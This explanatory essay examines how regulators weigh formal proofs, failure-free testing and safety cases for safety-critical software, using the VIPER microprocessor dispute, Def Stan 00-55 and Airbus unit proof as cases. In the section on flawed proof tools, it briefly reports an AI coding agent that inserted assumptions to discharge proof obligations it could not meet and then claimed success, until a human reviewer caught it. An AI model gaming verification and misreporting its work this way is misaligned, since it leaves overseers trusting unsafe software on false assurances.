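# What counts as adequate evidence to regulators when a proof covers only part of a system

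## What proofs, tests and safety cases show

Software operates the brakes of trains, the control surfaces of airliners and the shutdown systems of nuclear reactors. Before such a system goes into service, someone, usually a regulator, has to judge whether it is safe enough. Part of the evidence may be a formal proof, which shows mathematically that a program, or a model of it, meets a precise specification in every case the model allows. Such proofs are usually checked by computer, and producing them is called formal verification. A proof never covers a whole working system, so the regulator also has to decide how much testing, analysis, operating history and argument is enough to support the rest.

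In a cyber-physical system, software controls physical equipment. One example is a tank of compressed gas with a relief valve, where a sensor measures the pressure and a program on a small computer opens the valve when the reading reaches 150 bar. The programmers have proved the program correct, but nobody has tested the computer in the heat of the plant room or proved anything about the sensor, which has drifted and now reads 20 bar too low. When the real pressure is 165 bar, the program receives a reading of 145 and keeps the valve shut, as it should at that reading. The tank can therefore burst even though the proof is valid.

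### How a proof works

Before anyone can prove anything about the valve program, someone has to write down what it must do. This statement is the specification. For a single function it often takes the form of a contract, with a precondition that must hold when the function starts and a postcondition that must hold when it ends:

```
valve_command(reading)
  precondition:   reading is a whole number from 0 to 200
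  postcondition:  if reading >= 150, the result is OPEN;
                  otherwise the result is SHUT
```

A proof tool combines the contract with the program's text and derives a set of formulas, called proof obligations. If all of them are true, the program meets its contract. Suppose the program opens the valve for readings of at least 150 and shuts it otherwise. That gives one obligation for each branch, and an automatic solver confirms both. If the programmer had typed "greater than 150" by mistake, the obligation for the "shut" branch would be false, and the tool could report that it fails at a reading of exactly 150. Tests of the faulty program at 100, 149, 151 and 200 would all pass, so they would miss the mistake.

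In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI coding agents write encryption routines and network protocols in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for formal proofs. The code passed all 49,280 of its proof obligations. For most modules, the proofs established only that the program would not crash in certain ways, such as by reading outside the bounds of an array. Only a few modules, such as the AES cipher, also had a proof that they compute the right result. So a regulator who hears that software is "proved" has to ask which property the developers proved.

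The precondition in the contract is an assumption, a condition that the proof relies on but does not establish, so it needs separate evidence. The tank's safety also depends on two assumptions that the contract does not state. The reading must match the pressure in the tank, and the processor must execute its instructions properly.

### Where a proof stops

Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, splits the question of whether a system is right into four claims: that the requirements match what the customer wants, that the assumptions correctly describe the world, that the specification satisfies the requirements, and that the implementation satisfies the specification. Formal proof can help with the last two, because they compare one document with another, but it cannot settle whether a document matches somebody's intentions or the physical world.

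A wrong specification is the plainest case. If someone copied the figure of 150 bar from a stronger tank, the proof would still succeed. Philipp's collection contained real faults like this. One encryption routine packed two bits into each number, which was correct for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. It passed every proof obligation, and only published test values for the larger versions exposed the fault. In another module, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for deriving a secret key. The specification didn't require a proof of that formula, and the mistake surfaced only when the program tried to exchange encrypted messages with an independent implementation. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) makes the same point about security design: if the designers trust the wrong component and write that trust into the specification, the proof will succeed despite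 the mistake. But writing a specification at least forces them to state what they trust, and to do so earlier than they otherwise would.

Proofs also depend on how closely the model matches the real machine. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system. *What the Proofs Assume*, published by its developers, lists what they have not proved, including about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on one type of processor, about 1,200 lines that run when the system starts, the hardware itself, and any device that writes to memory without going through the processor. The model also leaves out timing, so the proof that secrets do not leak does not cover an attacker who measures how long operations take. The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, is often left unproved too. Philipp's proofs concern the source code, so they may not hold for the compiled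 program if the compiler makes an error. The seL4 developers have closed that gap on some processors by checking the compiled code as well.

A program with proofs can also fail in the parts they don't cover or in the software beneath it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 blog post by kirancodes, describes an attack on a file-compression program with proofs written in the language Lean. An AI agent fed the program 105 million hostile inputs and found no memory errors in its own code, which is strong evidence for proof where it applies. The agent did find a crash in the part that reads archive files, which had no proofs, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every Lean program relies.

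Proof tools can have bugs. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits got Lean to accept a short, invalid proof of that theorem. Lean's mathematical definition of a text operation gave a different answer from its compiled code, and any statement can be proved from such a contradiction. The trick works only where a proof relies on compiled code, and Lean lists that reliance among the proof's assumptions, where reviewers can check for it. People, and now AI agents, can also weaken the proofs they write. One of Philipp's agents could not meet some proof obligations, so it inserted commands that made the prover assume them and then reported success. A human reviewer caught the substitution.

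The environment and the people around the system remain outside the proof. A valve can freeze, or a technician can lock it for maintenance and forget to unlock it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, regarded this mismatch between the formal description and the real product as more fundamental than errors in proofs, which they expected better techniques to reduce. They also pointed out that someone who learns that a proof is wrong still doesn't know how often the system will fail, which could be constantly or almost never. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Without such figures, any number an assessor gives for the reliability of a proof is largely judgement.

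### What failure-free testing shows

A test can run the compiled program on its own computer, with the sensor and the valve attached, so it covers many of the parts that a proof leaves out. But it only samples the system's behaviour, and the limit on what a sample can support can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

Suppose the system fails on each demand with probability *p*, and the outcome of one test does not affect the next. It passes a single test with probability 1 − *p* and passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who wants confidence *c* that the failure probability is below *p* chooses *n* so that a system as bad as *p* would get through with a chance of only 1 − *c*:

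(1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − *c*, and so *n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a small failure probability *p* per demand, the number of failure-free tests needed for 99% confidence is roughly 4.6 divided by *p*. To support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 demands, a valve has to pass 4,603 tests without failure. At ten minutes per test, that takes about a month of continuous testing. A claim of less than one failure in 10,000 demands requires 46,050 tests, which take most of a year.

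Some claims concern a failure rate per hour, because the system works continuously. Rushby traces the best-known figure to US aviation guidance, under which a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. By the same arithmetic, supporting that claim would take 4.6 billion hours without failure, which is about 525,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft or 525 years for a thousand. The target is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

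The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), using a slightly different target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. The average wait for one failure would be 1,141,550 years with one unit on test, and 114 years with ten thousand. They also examined the shortcut of removing bugs one by one and extrapolating the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, the trend would have reached the target after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the 23rd alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

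In the formula, 99% confidence means that 99 out of 100 systems as bad as *p* would have failed at least once during the test. The probability that the claim is true also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for an assessor who starts with no relevant knowledge, the chance of a system surviving another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). A thousand hours without failure therefore give only an even chance of a thousand more. An assessor who wants an even chance of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, has to believe before testing that the system can run for close to a million hours without failure. Working out whether a proof can justify such a belief, and by how much, requires a separate calculation.

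Regulators have still approved systems that these tests cannot cover. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, who headed avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, an airliner it had certified.

Protection systems are easier to test because they act only when something else has gone wrong. The evidence depends on the number of demands tested, and a tester can often simulate years of demands quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a month, each taking a tenth of a second to test, would need only 16 days of testing to reach their target, compared with more than a million years for one with ten inputs a second. Few real systems combine such rare inputs with such fast tests, but this is why testing can support a claim of one failure in 1,000 or 10,000 demands on a safety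 system.

All these numbers hold only under conditions that someone has to check. The tests must resemble the demands of real use, in realistic proportions. For example, 4,603 runs at 80 bar would be worthless as evidence about what happens at 150. The test oracle, which decides whether each result is right or wrong, must itself be correct, or the tester will count failures as passes. The system must also stay the same. Repairing a fault creates a new program and may introduce a worse fault, so the earlier run no longer counts in full. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had made very long simulated test runs feasible, so doubts about the oracle and the test equipment mattered more. They also rejected the idea that testing stops at some fixed number for every system, which others had read into their earlier paper.

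### Safety cases

If neither proofs nor tests are enough alone, someone has to explain how they fit together. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, describe its three elements. A claim is a statement about the system, evidence is what supports the claim, and the argument explains why the evidence is enough. Large claims break down into smaller ones. For the tank, the top claim might be that excess pressure will not burst it, and the claims underneath might be these:

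| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The tank withstands 160 bar | Stress calculations and pressure tests |
| The reading stays within 5 bar of the true pressure | Calibration records and a second sensor |
| The program orders the valve open at every reading from 150 to 200 | Formal proof |
| The compiled program on its computer behaves as the source code does | Tests of the finished unit |
| The valve opens in time when ordered | Failure-free tests and maintenance records |

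The argument combines the claims in the rows. If the sensor reads 5 bar low, the valve still triggers at a true pressure of 155 bar, which leaves room for the pressure to rise another 5 bar while the valve opens. The drifted sensor from the beginning would make the claim in the second row false, and a reader of the safety case could see at once that the proof in the third row does not make up for it.

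Other things being equal, Bishop and colleagues prefer deterministic arguments, such as proofs, to probabilistic ones, such as reliability tests. They rank qualitative arguments, such as those based on compliance with a standard or the skill of the staff, last. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors, in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), that an important claim usually needs several "legs" with different types of evidence. A leg is one self-contained line of evidence and reasoning, so a proof and a long test run could be two legs for the same claim.

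In *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001) describe SW01, draft Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) rules for the software behind air traffic services. They judge that testing is convincing only up to an average of about 100,000 hours between failures, and that a long and rigorous argument has more places where something can be overlooked. In SW01 the CAA therefore expected a second, independent argument for the more demanding claims. It also expected every argument to include backing evidence, which shows that the main evidence can be trusted. For a proof, this might be a record of the proof tool's reliability.

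### Prescribed methods and goals

Penny and colleagues explain the two main styles of regulation using the example of a cliff. A prescriptive rule requires the owner to put up a one-metre-high rail along the edge, while a goal-based rule requires the owner to prevent people from falling off the cliff. Under the goal-based rule, the owner chooses how to do this and must argue that the chosen means work.

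British regulators moved from prescriptive rules towards setting goals after the Robens report of 1972 on safety at work and Lord Cullen's inquiry of 1990 into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster. If a rule prescribes a guard rail, a company that installs one has complied with the law, and if someone falls anyway the fault seems to lie with whoever wrote the rule. Prescriptive rules also preserve the best practice of the year they were written, so they suit new technology badly. But when the rules set goals instead, the regulator has to judge arguments of very different kinds and qualities. SW01 therefore limited what the CAA would accept as an argument, with five levels of rigour according to the risk.

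DO-178C, the standard guidance for civil aircraft software, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, observes that guidelines like this specify what evidence to produce but don't explain why it is sufficient. Airliner software has a good safety record. Rushby knew of no serious airliner incident that investigators had traced to faulty software, although they had traced some to faulty requirements. But a developer who wants to use a different method has to show that it meets the same objectives, which is hard when the document does not explain why its own methods meet them.

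*Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation*, a research paper for the British government, found that most regimes are hybrids of the two styles, such as goals with optional guidelines attached. The difference still matters to a developer with a partial proof. Under a list of objectives, the developer seeks certification credit, which means the regulator accepts that the proof satisfies a particular item and requires nothing else for it. Under a goal, the developer has to show which claim the proof supports and then find evidence for all the other claims.

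## The VIPER microprocessor and the dispute over the word "proved"

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence, designed the VIPER microprocessor in the 1980s for equipment whose failure could kill people. VIPER stands for Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability. RSRE and Charter Technologies, a small company licensed to sell VIPER products, told customers that there was a mathematical proof of the design, although nobody had finished one. Charter later sued the ministry, partly over the claim.

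Kershaw (1987), in *The VIPER Microprocessor*, explained that RSRE did not trust ordinary chips because they were too complex to verify, their makers could change the design later, and they tended to ignore errors such as arithmetic overflow, when a result is too large for the chip to store. Regulators such as the Civil Aviation Authority also insisted on seeing all the design and manufacturing details of a safety-critical system, which chip makers were reluctant to disclose. Kershaw and his colleagues John Cullyer and Clive Pygott therefore kept VIPER simple. For example, they left out interrupts, which are signals that let an outside device break into a running program. The chip stopped and signalled an error if a signed addition overflowed or the memory failed to reply within 63 clock cycles, so that a backup could take over.

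### Four levels of description

The team could not prove in a single step that thousands of logic gates carried out VIPER's instructions correctly. They described the processor at four levels instead, and planned to prove that each level matched the one above it. An instruction that adds a number from memory to a register looks different at each level:

1. The top-level specification gives only the result, as a function from the contents of the memory and registers before the instruction to their contents afterwards.
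2. The major-state machine breaks the instruction into phases, such as fetching it, reading the memory and doing the arithmetic.
3. The block model describes the components that do the work, such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic and logic unit (ALU).
4. The gate-level design lists the individual logic gates and their connections.

NASA commissioned two specialists in hardware verification to check the links between these levels. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, found only one complete formal proof:

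| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level specification to major-state machine | A hand proof, later a machine-checked proof | Proved by machine, after corrections |
| Major-state machine to block model | An unfinished machine proof that bypassed the major-state machine, and informal inspection | Open |
| Block model to gate-level design | Simulation, and engineering argument for the complete ALU | Simulated, without proof that the simulation covered every case |

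### Cohn's proofs and warnings

Cullyer took three weeks to write the first proof by hand. RSRE then hired Avra Cohn, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, to repeat it with a theorem prover called HOL. That took six months and more than a million steps of inference. Cohn (1988), in *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor*, set out what the proof established. Suppose the major-state machine begins an instruction at time *n* and needs *d* steps to finish it. Then

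state(*n* + *d*) = NEXT(state(*n*))

where NEXT is the top-level specification. In other words, working through the phases one by one gives the same memory and registers as the specification gives in one go. There are 24 possible sequences of phases, and Cohn proved the equation for each. A procedure call, for instance, takes four steps.

The work also exposed mistakes in the specifications. In the major-state machine, the check for illegal instructions was applied to the previous instruction rather than the one just fetched, so the conclusion of Cullyer's hand proof was false. The chips did not have this fault, because the major-state machine was only an aid to the proofs and nobody built anything from it.

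Cohn next skipped the major-state machine and tried to prove directly that the block model matched the top-level specification. By May 1988 her partial proof ran to more than seven million steps. She stopped because finishing would have taken a great deal more work of little research interest, and HOL lacked the necessary theorems about strings of bits. For example, to add two 32-bit numbers, the top-level specification extends them, adds them to get 34 bits and keeps the last 32, while the block model keeps the last 32 bits of a 33-bit sum. A person can see that these results agree, because extra bits at the front do not affect the last 32, but HOL required a proof, and other cases were much less obvious.

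Cohn gave her partial results to the VIPER team, who looked through them and found no obvious errors. But she warned that the results for addition, subtraction and comparison were not obviously right or wrong. She urged great care in calling the block model "verified", since she had only analysed it and others had only inspected it. She also objected to the word "correct", which readers might take to mean the chip would do what its designers intended.

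### The review for NASA

RSRE had compared the block model with the gates by simulating both and checking that their outputs agreed. Trying every input would have taken too long, so it used a shortcut called "intelligent exhaustion". If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so a single test covers two cases. This method is as conclusive as trying every input if the test patterns together cover them all, but RSRE never proved that its patterns did. It ran more than 6,000 patterns and found errors that Pygott considered virtually impossible to find by ordinary simulation.

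The shortcut works badly for arithmetic, because a carry can depend on every digit. Checking the carry from an adder for *n*-bit numbers takes on the order of 2^(*n*+2) patterns, which is 64 for 4-bit numbers and about 17 billion for VIPER's 32-bit numbers. The engineers therefore simulated the ALU in 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering argument for the circuits that joined the eight slices. Cohn's attempted proof started from a complete 32-bit unit, so neither the simulation nor the proof covered those joining circuits. The simulation and the proof also used different languages, and RSRE had translated the block model from one to the other by hand.

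Brock and Hunt also found gaps in the top-level specification, which limited what even the finished proof could cover. The specification left out resets, errors forced from outside and the stop when memory fails to reply, so some of the features meant to make VIPER safe had no proof. It also did not define how strings of bits represent positive and negative numbers, so a programmer could not use it to prove that a program running on VIPER added two such numbers correctly. Pygott's *Formal Specification of the VIPER Microprocessor in HOL* (1990) added an annex on the meaning of carry and overflow, but still left resets and forced errors outside the formal specification.

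Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified". They accepted that RSRE had verified it in the traditional engineering sense, through extensive simulation and informal checks, and they admired the attempt. Cullyer, RSRE's former chief scientist on the project, did not dismiss them as rivals, although their employer, Computational Logic, was developing its own proved microprocessor. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, he wrote "agreed" repeatedly in the margins of a draft of their report.

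Kershaw, by then the project leader, replied in a foreword to Brock and Hunt's review. He acknowledged that the proof was incomplete in several areas of computer arithmetic, but he was confident that the implementation was correct because of "careful (but informal) argument, simulation, and testing of actual chips". He considered intelligent exhaustion sound but too dependent on human diligence, and RSRE had since replaced it with a new tool called NODEN. In August 1989 NODEN confirmed the low-level design of a later version, VIPER 1A, except for the comparators that let two chips check each other, which had too many inputs for the tool. Kershaw expected that the highest assurance would usually need a combination of methods. RSRE was paying for a second, independent gate-level design to guard against faults in the design software and the manufacturing process, which no proof of VIPER covered.

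### Charter's claim against the ministry

Customers had read much bolder descriptions. In 1987 Kershaw had written that formal techniques "have shown that the design implies the top-level specification". In a 1988 advertisement, Digby Dyke, Charter's managing director, promised a proof that "the chip conforms" to its specification. Kershaw had already explained in his report that proof in the mathematical sense is meaningless for a physical object, which can wear out or be damaged.

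Charter had obtained its licence in January 1988. Cohn's critical report reached RSRE that May, but Charter said it did not see her findings until mid-1989. These dates come from a July 1990 *Computer Weekly* article, which Windley forwarded to a mailing list (*VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, 1990). By then VIPER's first civil customer, the Australian company Teknis, was also threatening legal action. Teknis was using the chip to control railway signals and crossings, and it wanted assurances that VIPER could meet the claims made for it. The ministry answered that this was "a matter of interpretation of the words used". Marconi, which made prototype chips, wanted to discuss what the ministry could guarantee, but the ministry cancelled the meeting.

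In January 1991 Charter took the ministry to the High Court, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested this. Charter went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no court ruled on whether VIPER had been "proved". It is also unclear how much money Charter lost because of the claim, since MacKenzie gives other reasons for VIPER's poor sales. The chip was too slow and simple for many uses, and customers preferred familiar chips, even ones with known bugs. Government policy also prevented the ministry from requiring its suppliers to use VIPER.

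The ministry itself had hardly used the chip. In 1988 a defence minister expected it to be used in critical equipment from the early 1990s, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament. In May 1991 another minister, Kenneth Carlisle, said that none of the ministry's safety-critical systems currently used it. He also described the disagreement over "proved" as a debate among theoreticians, said that nobody had found an error in the design, and called VIPER the best processor design available for safety-critical work (Hansard, 1991).

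Nobody had found an error in the chip. This was evidence about the chip, but it did not answer Charter's complaint, because a buyer who pays for a proved design is paying for a reason to believe that no errors remain.

### Two meanings of "proof"

In the strict sense, a proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each either an axiom or derived from earlier formulas by fixed, mechanical rules. MacKenzie takes this definition from Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who built a theorem prover and were colleagues of Brock and Hunt. By this standard, only Cohn's first result was a proof about VIPER.

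Martyn Thomas, head of the software company Praxis, defended the looser reading after the lawsuit ended. He pointed out that if only formal derivations count, most of mathematics is unproved. Mathematicians accept an argument when it convinces other experts who have examined it, and Thomas thought this should be good enough for engineers. The ministry's defence is confidential, so it is not known whether it would have argued the same in court.

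Thomas was right about how mathematicians work, but the same observation can be used to argue against proofs of computer systems. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had argued that mathematical proofs earn trust because colleagues read them, reuse them and connect them to other results. They wrote that a proof of a program is usually so long and dull that nobody will do that, so people have to take it on faith. Defenders of formal proof replied that whether a theorem follows from its axioms doesn't depend on how many people accept it.

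The looser reading of "proved" would not have justified the strongest claims for VIPER either. An expert checking the argument informally would still have asked whether the 6,000 patterns covered every case, and whether the subtractions and comparisons in the block model agreed with the specification. RSRE had no complete answer to either question. The hand proof that Cohn later overturned also gives reason to be wary of informal arguments about designs with this many cases.

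### Defence Standard 00-55

In April 1991, while Charter's claim was pending, the ministry issued an interim version of Defence Standard 00-55, its rules for buying safety-critical software. The standard defined two kinds of mathematical argument. A "Formal Proof" was a strict sequence of logical formulas, much as Boyer and Moore described. A "Rigorous Argument" was the kind of reasoning that scientists publish in journals for peer review, and the ministry called it "no substitute" for a formal proof. The standard applied to software, but under its definitions most of the case for the ministry's own chip, VIPER, would have counted at best as rigorous argument.

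The ministry asked for formal proof that the programs most crucial to safety correctly implemented their specifications, although it could grant exceptions. The idea was older than the dispute over VIPER. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* (Tierney, 1991) traces the standard to work inside the ministry in the early 1980s and describes the controversy over a draft in 1989, much of it about the role of formal methods. In 1986 a government advisory council also recommended that proof eventually be mandatory for any system whose failure could cause more than ten deaths.

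The Ministry of Defence replaced the interim standard with the full *Def Stan 00-55* in 1997. According to Escher Technologies, which sells proof tools, the full standard required formal methods of specification and design, static analysis (examining the code without running it) and dynamic testing (running it). Developers of less critical software could leave out some of these methods if they justified the omission. Software at the two highest of the four safety levels always needed a formal specification, and at the highest level developers also had to analyse mathematically what the code computes. So a developer of the most critical software could not offer a proof in place of testing, or tests in place of formal methods.

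The ministry declared the standard obsolete on 29 April 2005. Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, writes that people expected a companion standard, 00-56, to provide the guidance on software instead. The fourth issue of 00-56 was goal-based, so someone had to judge whether each developer's evidence was enough. *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4*, a conference paper on the new approach, calls this one of the most subtle questions in constructing a safety argument.

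According to Jolliffe, several attempts to give suppliers clear guidance under 00-56 failed. The obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards, and the ministry decided to reissue it. By 2015 the third issue of 00-55 was in force, and Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2015), proposed removing 00-56 from the software clause of its airworthiness rules.

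## Airbus flight software: proof in place of some tests

The Ministry of Defence's standard 00-55 required developers of the most critical software to test it even when they had a proof. Civil aviation authorities have been more flexible. Airbus persuaded them to accept proofs in place of some tests on the A380, and it has since used the same method on the A400M military transport and the A350. The proofs replace only tests of individual functions, and Airbus had to find other ways to do everything else those tests had done.

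### How DO-178 works

RTCA, an American standards body, publishes DO-178, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the equivalent ED-12. The guidance divides the development of software into layers:

1. System requirements: what the equipment must do.
2. High-level requirements: what the software must do, for example that it never enters a certain error state.
3. Low-level requirements: what each function must compute from its inputs. An architecture shows how the functions fit together.
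4. Source code: the program as the programmers write it.
5. Executable object code: the compiled program that runs on the aircraft.

Developers must verify that each layer complies with the one above it and that every item traces back to a requirement. The number of objectives they must meet depends on the software's level, which reflects the harm a failure could do. Levels run from A, which includes flight controls, to E, for which Aerospace Testing International gives the example of in-flight entertainment.

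For the upper layers, reviews and analyses are enough. For the executable code, the 1992 version, DO-178B, provided only for tests. Developers derive these tests from the requirements and include both normal and abnormal inputs. They must also show that they have tested enough, partly by measuring structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that the tests exercised. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If a program opens a valve only when the pressure is high and the lock is off, this takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

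*Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, gives three possible reasons why tests leave some code unexercised. Someone may have forgotten a test, someone may have forgotten a requirement, or the code may be dead or deactivated. Measuring structural coverage therefore helps to find missing requirements and code that no requirement calls for. A developer who replaces the tests with a proof loses this check.

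Proof was attractive partly as a way to reduce the cost of verification. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013), co-written by engineers from Airbus, Dassault Aviation and the tool maker AdaCore, says that verification can cost an avionics project up to seven times as much as the rest of its development.

### From "alternative method" to DO-333

DO-178B mentioned formal methods only as a possible "alternative method". The applicant alone had to convince the authority that these methods deserved certification credit. One user of the guidance complained that there were no objective criteria for evaluating a project that used them. In *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, Joyce (2011) wrote that persuading the authorities to accept proofs on the A380 was apparently "not a trivial matter".

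Coverage was the hardest part of the argument. A proof can show that a function has a property for every input, but the function may also do things that no property describes. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that Airbus used both proofs and reviews to argue to the authorities that its set of properties was complete.

In 2005 RTCA and EUROCAE began revising DO-178B and formed a subgroup on formal methods. Its members included Joyce, engineers from Airbus and Dassault, and staff of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The subgroup's work became DO-333, a supplement that RTCA published with DO-178C in December 2011. Applicants no longer have to justify formal methods as an alternative and can use them for a few objectives or as the main evidence for many.

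However, the supplement requires that the notation have a precise mathematical meaning and that the method be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The developer must also describe and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send.

A formal model must also be a "conservative representation" of the software, meaning that whatever is true of the model is true of the software. Joyce gives the example of a power supply that responds to three inputs, *x*, *y* and *z*. An engineer simplifies the model by leaving out *y*, and can then prove that after *z* the power stays off until the next *x*. This is false of the real system, where *y* can also turn the power on. A conservative model would allow the power to come on at any time after *z*. The engineer could prove less with it, but the results would hold for the real system. Joyce worried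 that nobody had settled how an applicant should show that a model is conservative when the original requirement is in ordinary language.

### How unit proof works

Airbus calls its method unit proof, after the unit tests it replaces, and has used it in development since 2002. While designing the software, an engineer writes the low-level requirements of each function as a contract, with preconditions, postconditions and a list of the data the function may use. An engineer then writes the function in C and gives the code and contract to a proof tool, originally Caveat. The tool works out how data moves through the code, and the engineer compares the result with the design. The tool then tries to prove that the code fulfils the contract, and the engineer examines any proof the tool could not finish.

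Each proof covers one function. If that function calls another, the tool replaces the called function with a stub, a simplified stand-in. Unit proof can therefore miss a fault caused by a wrong assumption in one function about what another does. Souyris and colleagues were working on an "integration proof" for groups of functions, but they knew of no affordable way to prove that a whole avionics program met its requirements.

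Airbus also left run-time errors, such as an overflow or a division by zero, out of unit proof. Such an error can invalidate a proof about what a function computes, because the C language may not define what the program does afterwards. Souyris and colleagues therefore called for additional checks wherever a proof method does not detect run-time errors. For these checks, Airbus had relied on design rules, tests and code reviews, and it later used the tool Astrée to prove that no such errors could occur in a complete program.

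A unit test runs the compiled program, whereas these proofs concern the source code. DO-333 therefore adds the objective of showing that properties proved of the source code also hold for the object code. Airbus analysed the compiler's output, including the effects of the compiler's settings. It later began to adopt CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code does.

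Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, suggests a check that takes less work for programs in SPARK, the language Philipp's agents used. Developers run their integration tests with the contracts switched on, so the program checks each contract as it runs. If the compiler had broken a proved property, a contract would very probably fail. They then repeat the tests with the contracts switched off and compare the outputs. This is weaker evidence than a proof of the compiler because it covers only the cases the tests reach.

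### What Airbus still tested

The high-level requirements on these projects were in ordinary language, so Airbus had no formal statement to prove the software against. Instead, it tested the integrated software against the requirements, and these tests also covered timing and properties that depend on the hardware. Airbus used tools to calculate upper limits on running time and memory use from the compiled program, but did not treat those calculations as an alternative to testing.

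Souyris and colleagues give another reason for keeping many tests. When Airbus develops a new aircraft, it builds much of the hardware almost from scratch, particularly for flight controls. Running the software on the new computers also exposes faults in the computers, so removing tests leaves fewer chances to find them. Brown and colleagues expected testing to remain mandatory and the main way to verify executable code, even with the new supplement.

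### Four activities in place of structural coverage

DO-333 replaces structural coverage with four activities, which Moy and Ledinot call cover, complete, dataflow and extraneous. A small function from Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues (2018), in *Formalise to automate*, shows what each one adds. It comes from an Airbus driver for hardware that moves data around a computer's memory without occupying the processor. Other software calls the function to find out whether a transfer has finished. In simplified form, it looks like this:

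```
transfer_status(channel)

  contract:
    read the channel's status register exactly once
    busy bit is 1                       -> BUSY
    busy bit is 0 and error bit is 1    -> ERROR
    busy bit is 0 and error bit is 0    -> OK

  code:
    status = channel.register
    if      (status & 4)    return BUSY
    else if (status & 16)   return ERROR
    else                    return OK
```

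The status register holds 32 bits. The expression `status & 4` picks out the busy bit, and `status & 16` picks out the error bit.

*Cover* means verifying each requirement completely. Three tests, with the register at 4, 16 and 0, would exercise every line and branch of this code. If the programmer had typed 12 in place of 4, the code would also check an unused bit worth 8, and all three tests would still pass. The proof would fail, because it covers all 4.3 billion possible values of the register, and at a value of 8 the faulty code returns BUSY where the contract requires OK.

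The developer must also verify the assumptions behind the proof. This proof assumes that the caller supplies a valid address for the channel, and Airbus uses Astrée to check assumptions of that kind. It also assumes that the hardware sets the two bits as its data sheet describes. Analysis of the C code cannot establish this, so the developer needs evidence about the hardware.

Requirements are *complete* if they define an output for every input and an input condition for every output. The two bits have four possible combinations, and each fits exactly one case in the contract. If the designer had left out the last case, the proof tool would have reported that no case covered two zeros. Airbus engineers also read the contracts to check that each one gives every output a definite value.

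A contract can pass these checks and still lack a requirement. In the Airbus design, OK means the transfer succeeded. But the busy bit also returns to 0 when something aborts the transfer. If an abort also leaves the error bit at 0, the function will report success for a transfer that never finished, and it will still provably meet its contract. This may be harmless if the calling software handles aborts another way, but only someone who knows the rest of the system can tell. Moy and Ledinot accept that formal methods cannot detect all missing requirements. Under the guidance Brown and colleagues describe, developers who cannot show that their requirements are complete have to go back to structural coverage.

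*Dataflow* means checking that the outputs depend only on the data the design allows. Here the function's answer may depend only on the status register of the channel in question. If the programmer read another channel's register by mistake, the analysis would show a dependency that isn't in the design. The contract also limits how often the function may read the register. If the code read it once for each bit, it might combine the busy bit from one moment with the error bit from another.

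*Extraneous* means looking for code that no requirement calls for. Suppose the programmer had added, just before the last line, a branch that resets the channel if the busy bit is 1. The branch could never run, because the first line of the decision already handles that case. The function would still meet its contract and the proof would succeed, but a later change to the code might allow the branch to run. Tests would have shown that the branch never ran.

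DO-333 requires developers to find unreachable code by review or by an analysis "other than formal". Moy and Ledinot explain that any practical formal tool would miss some of it, and DO-178C does not allow tools that can miss what they are supposed to detect. For this purpose, Airbus replaced a mechanical measurement with an independent reading of the source code.

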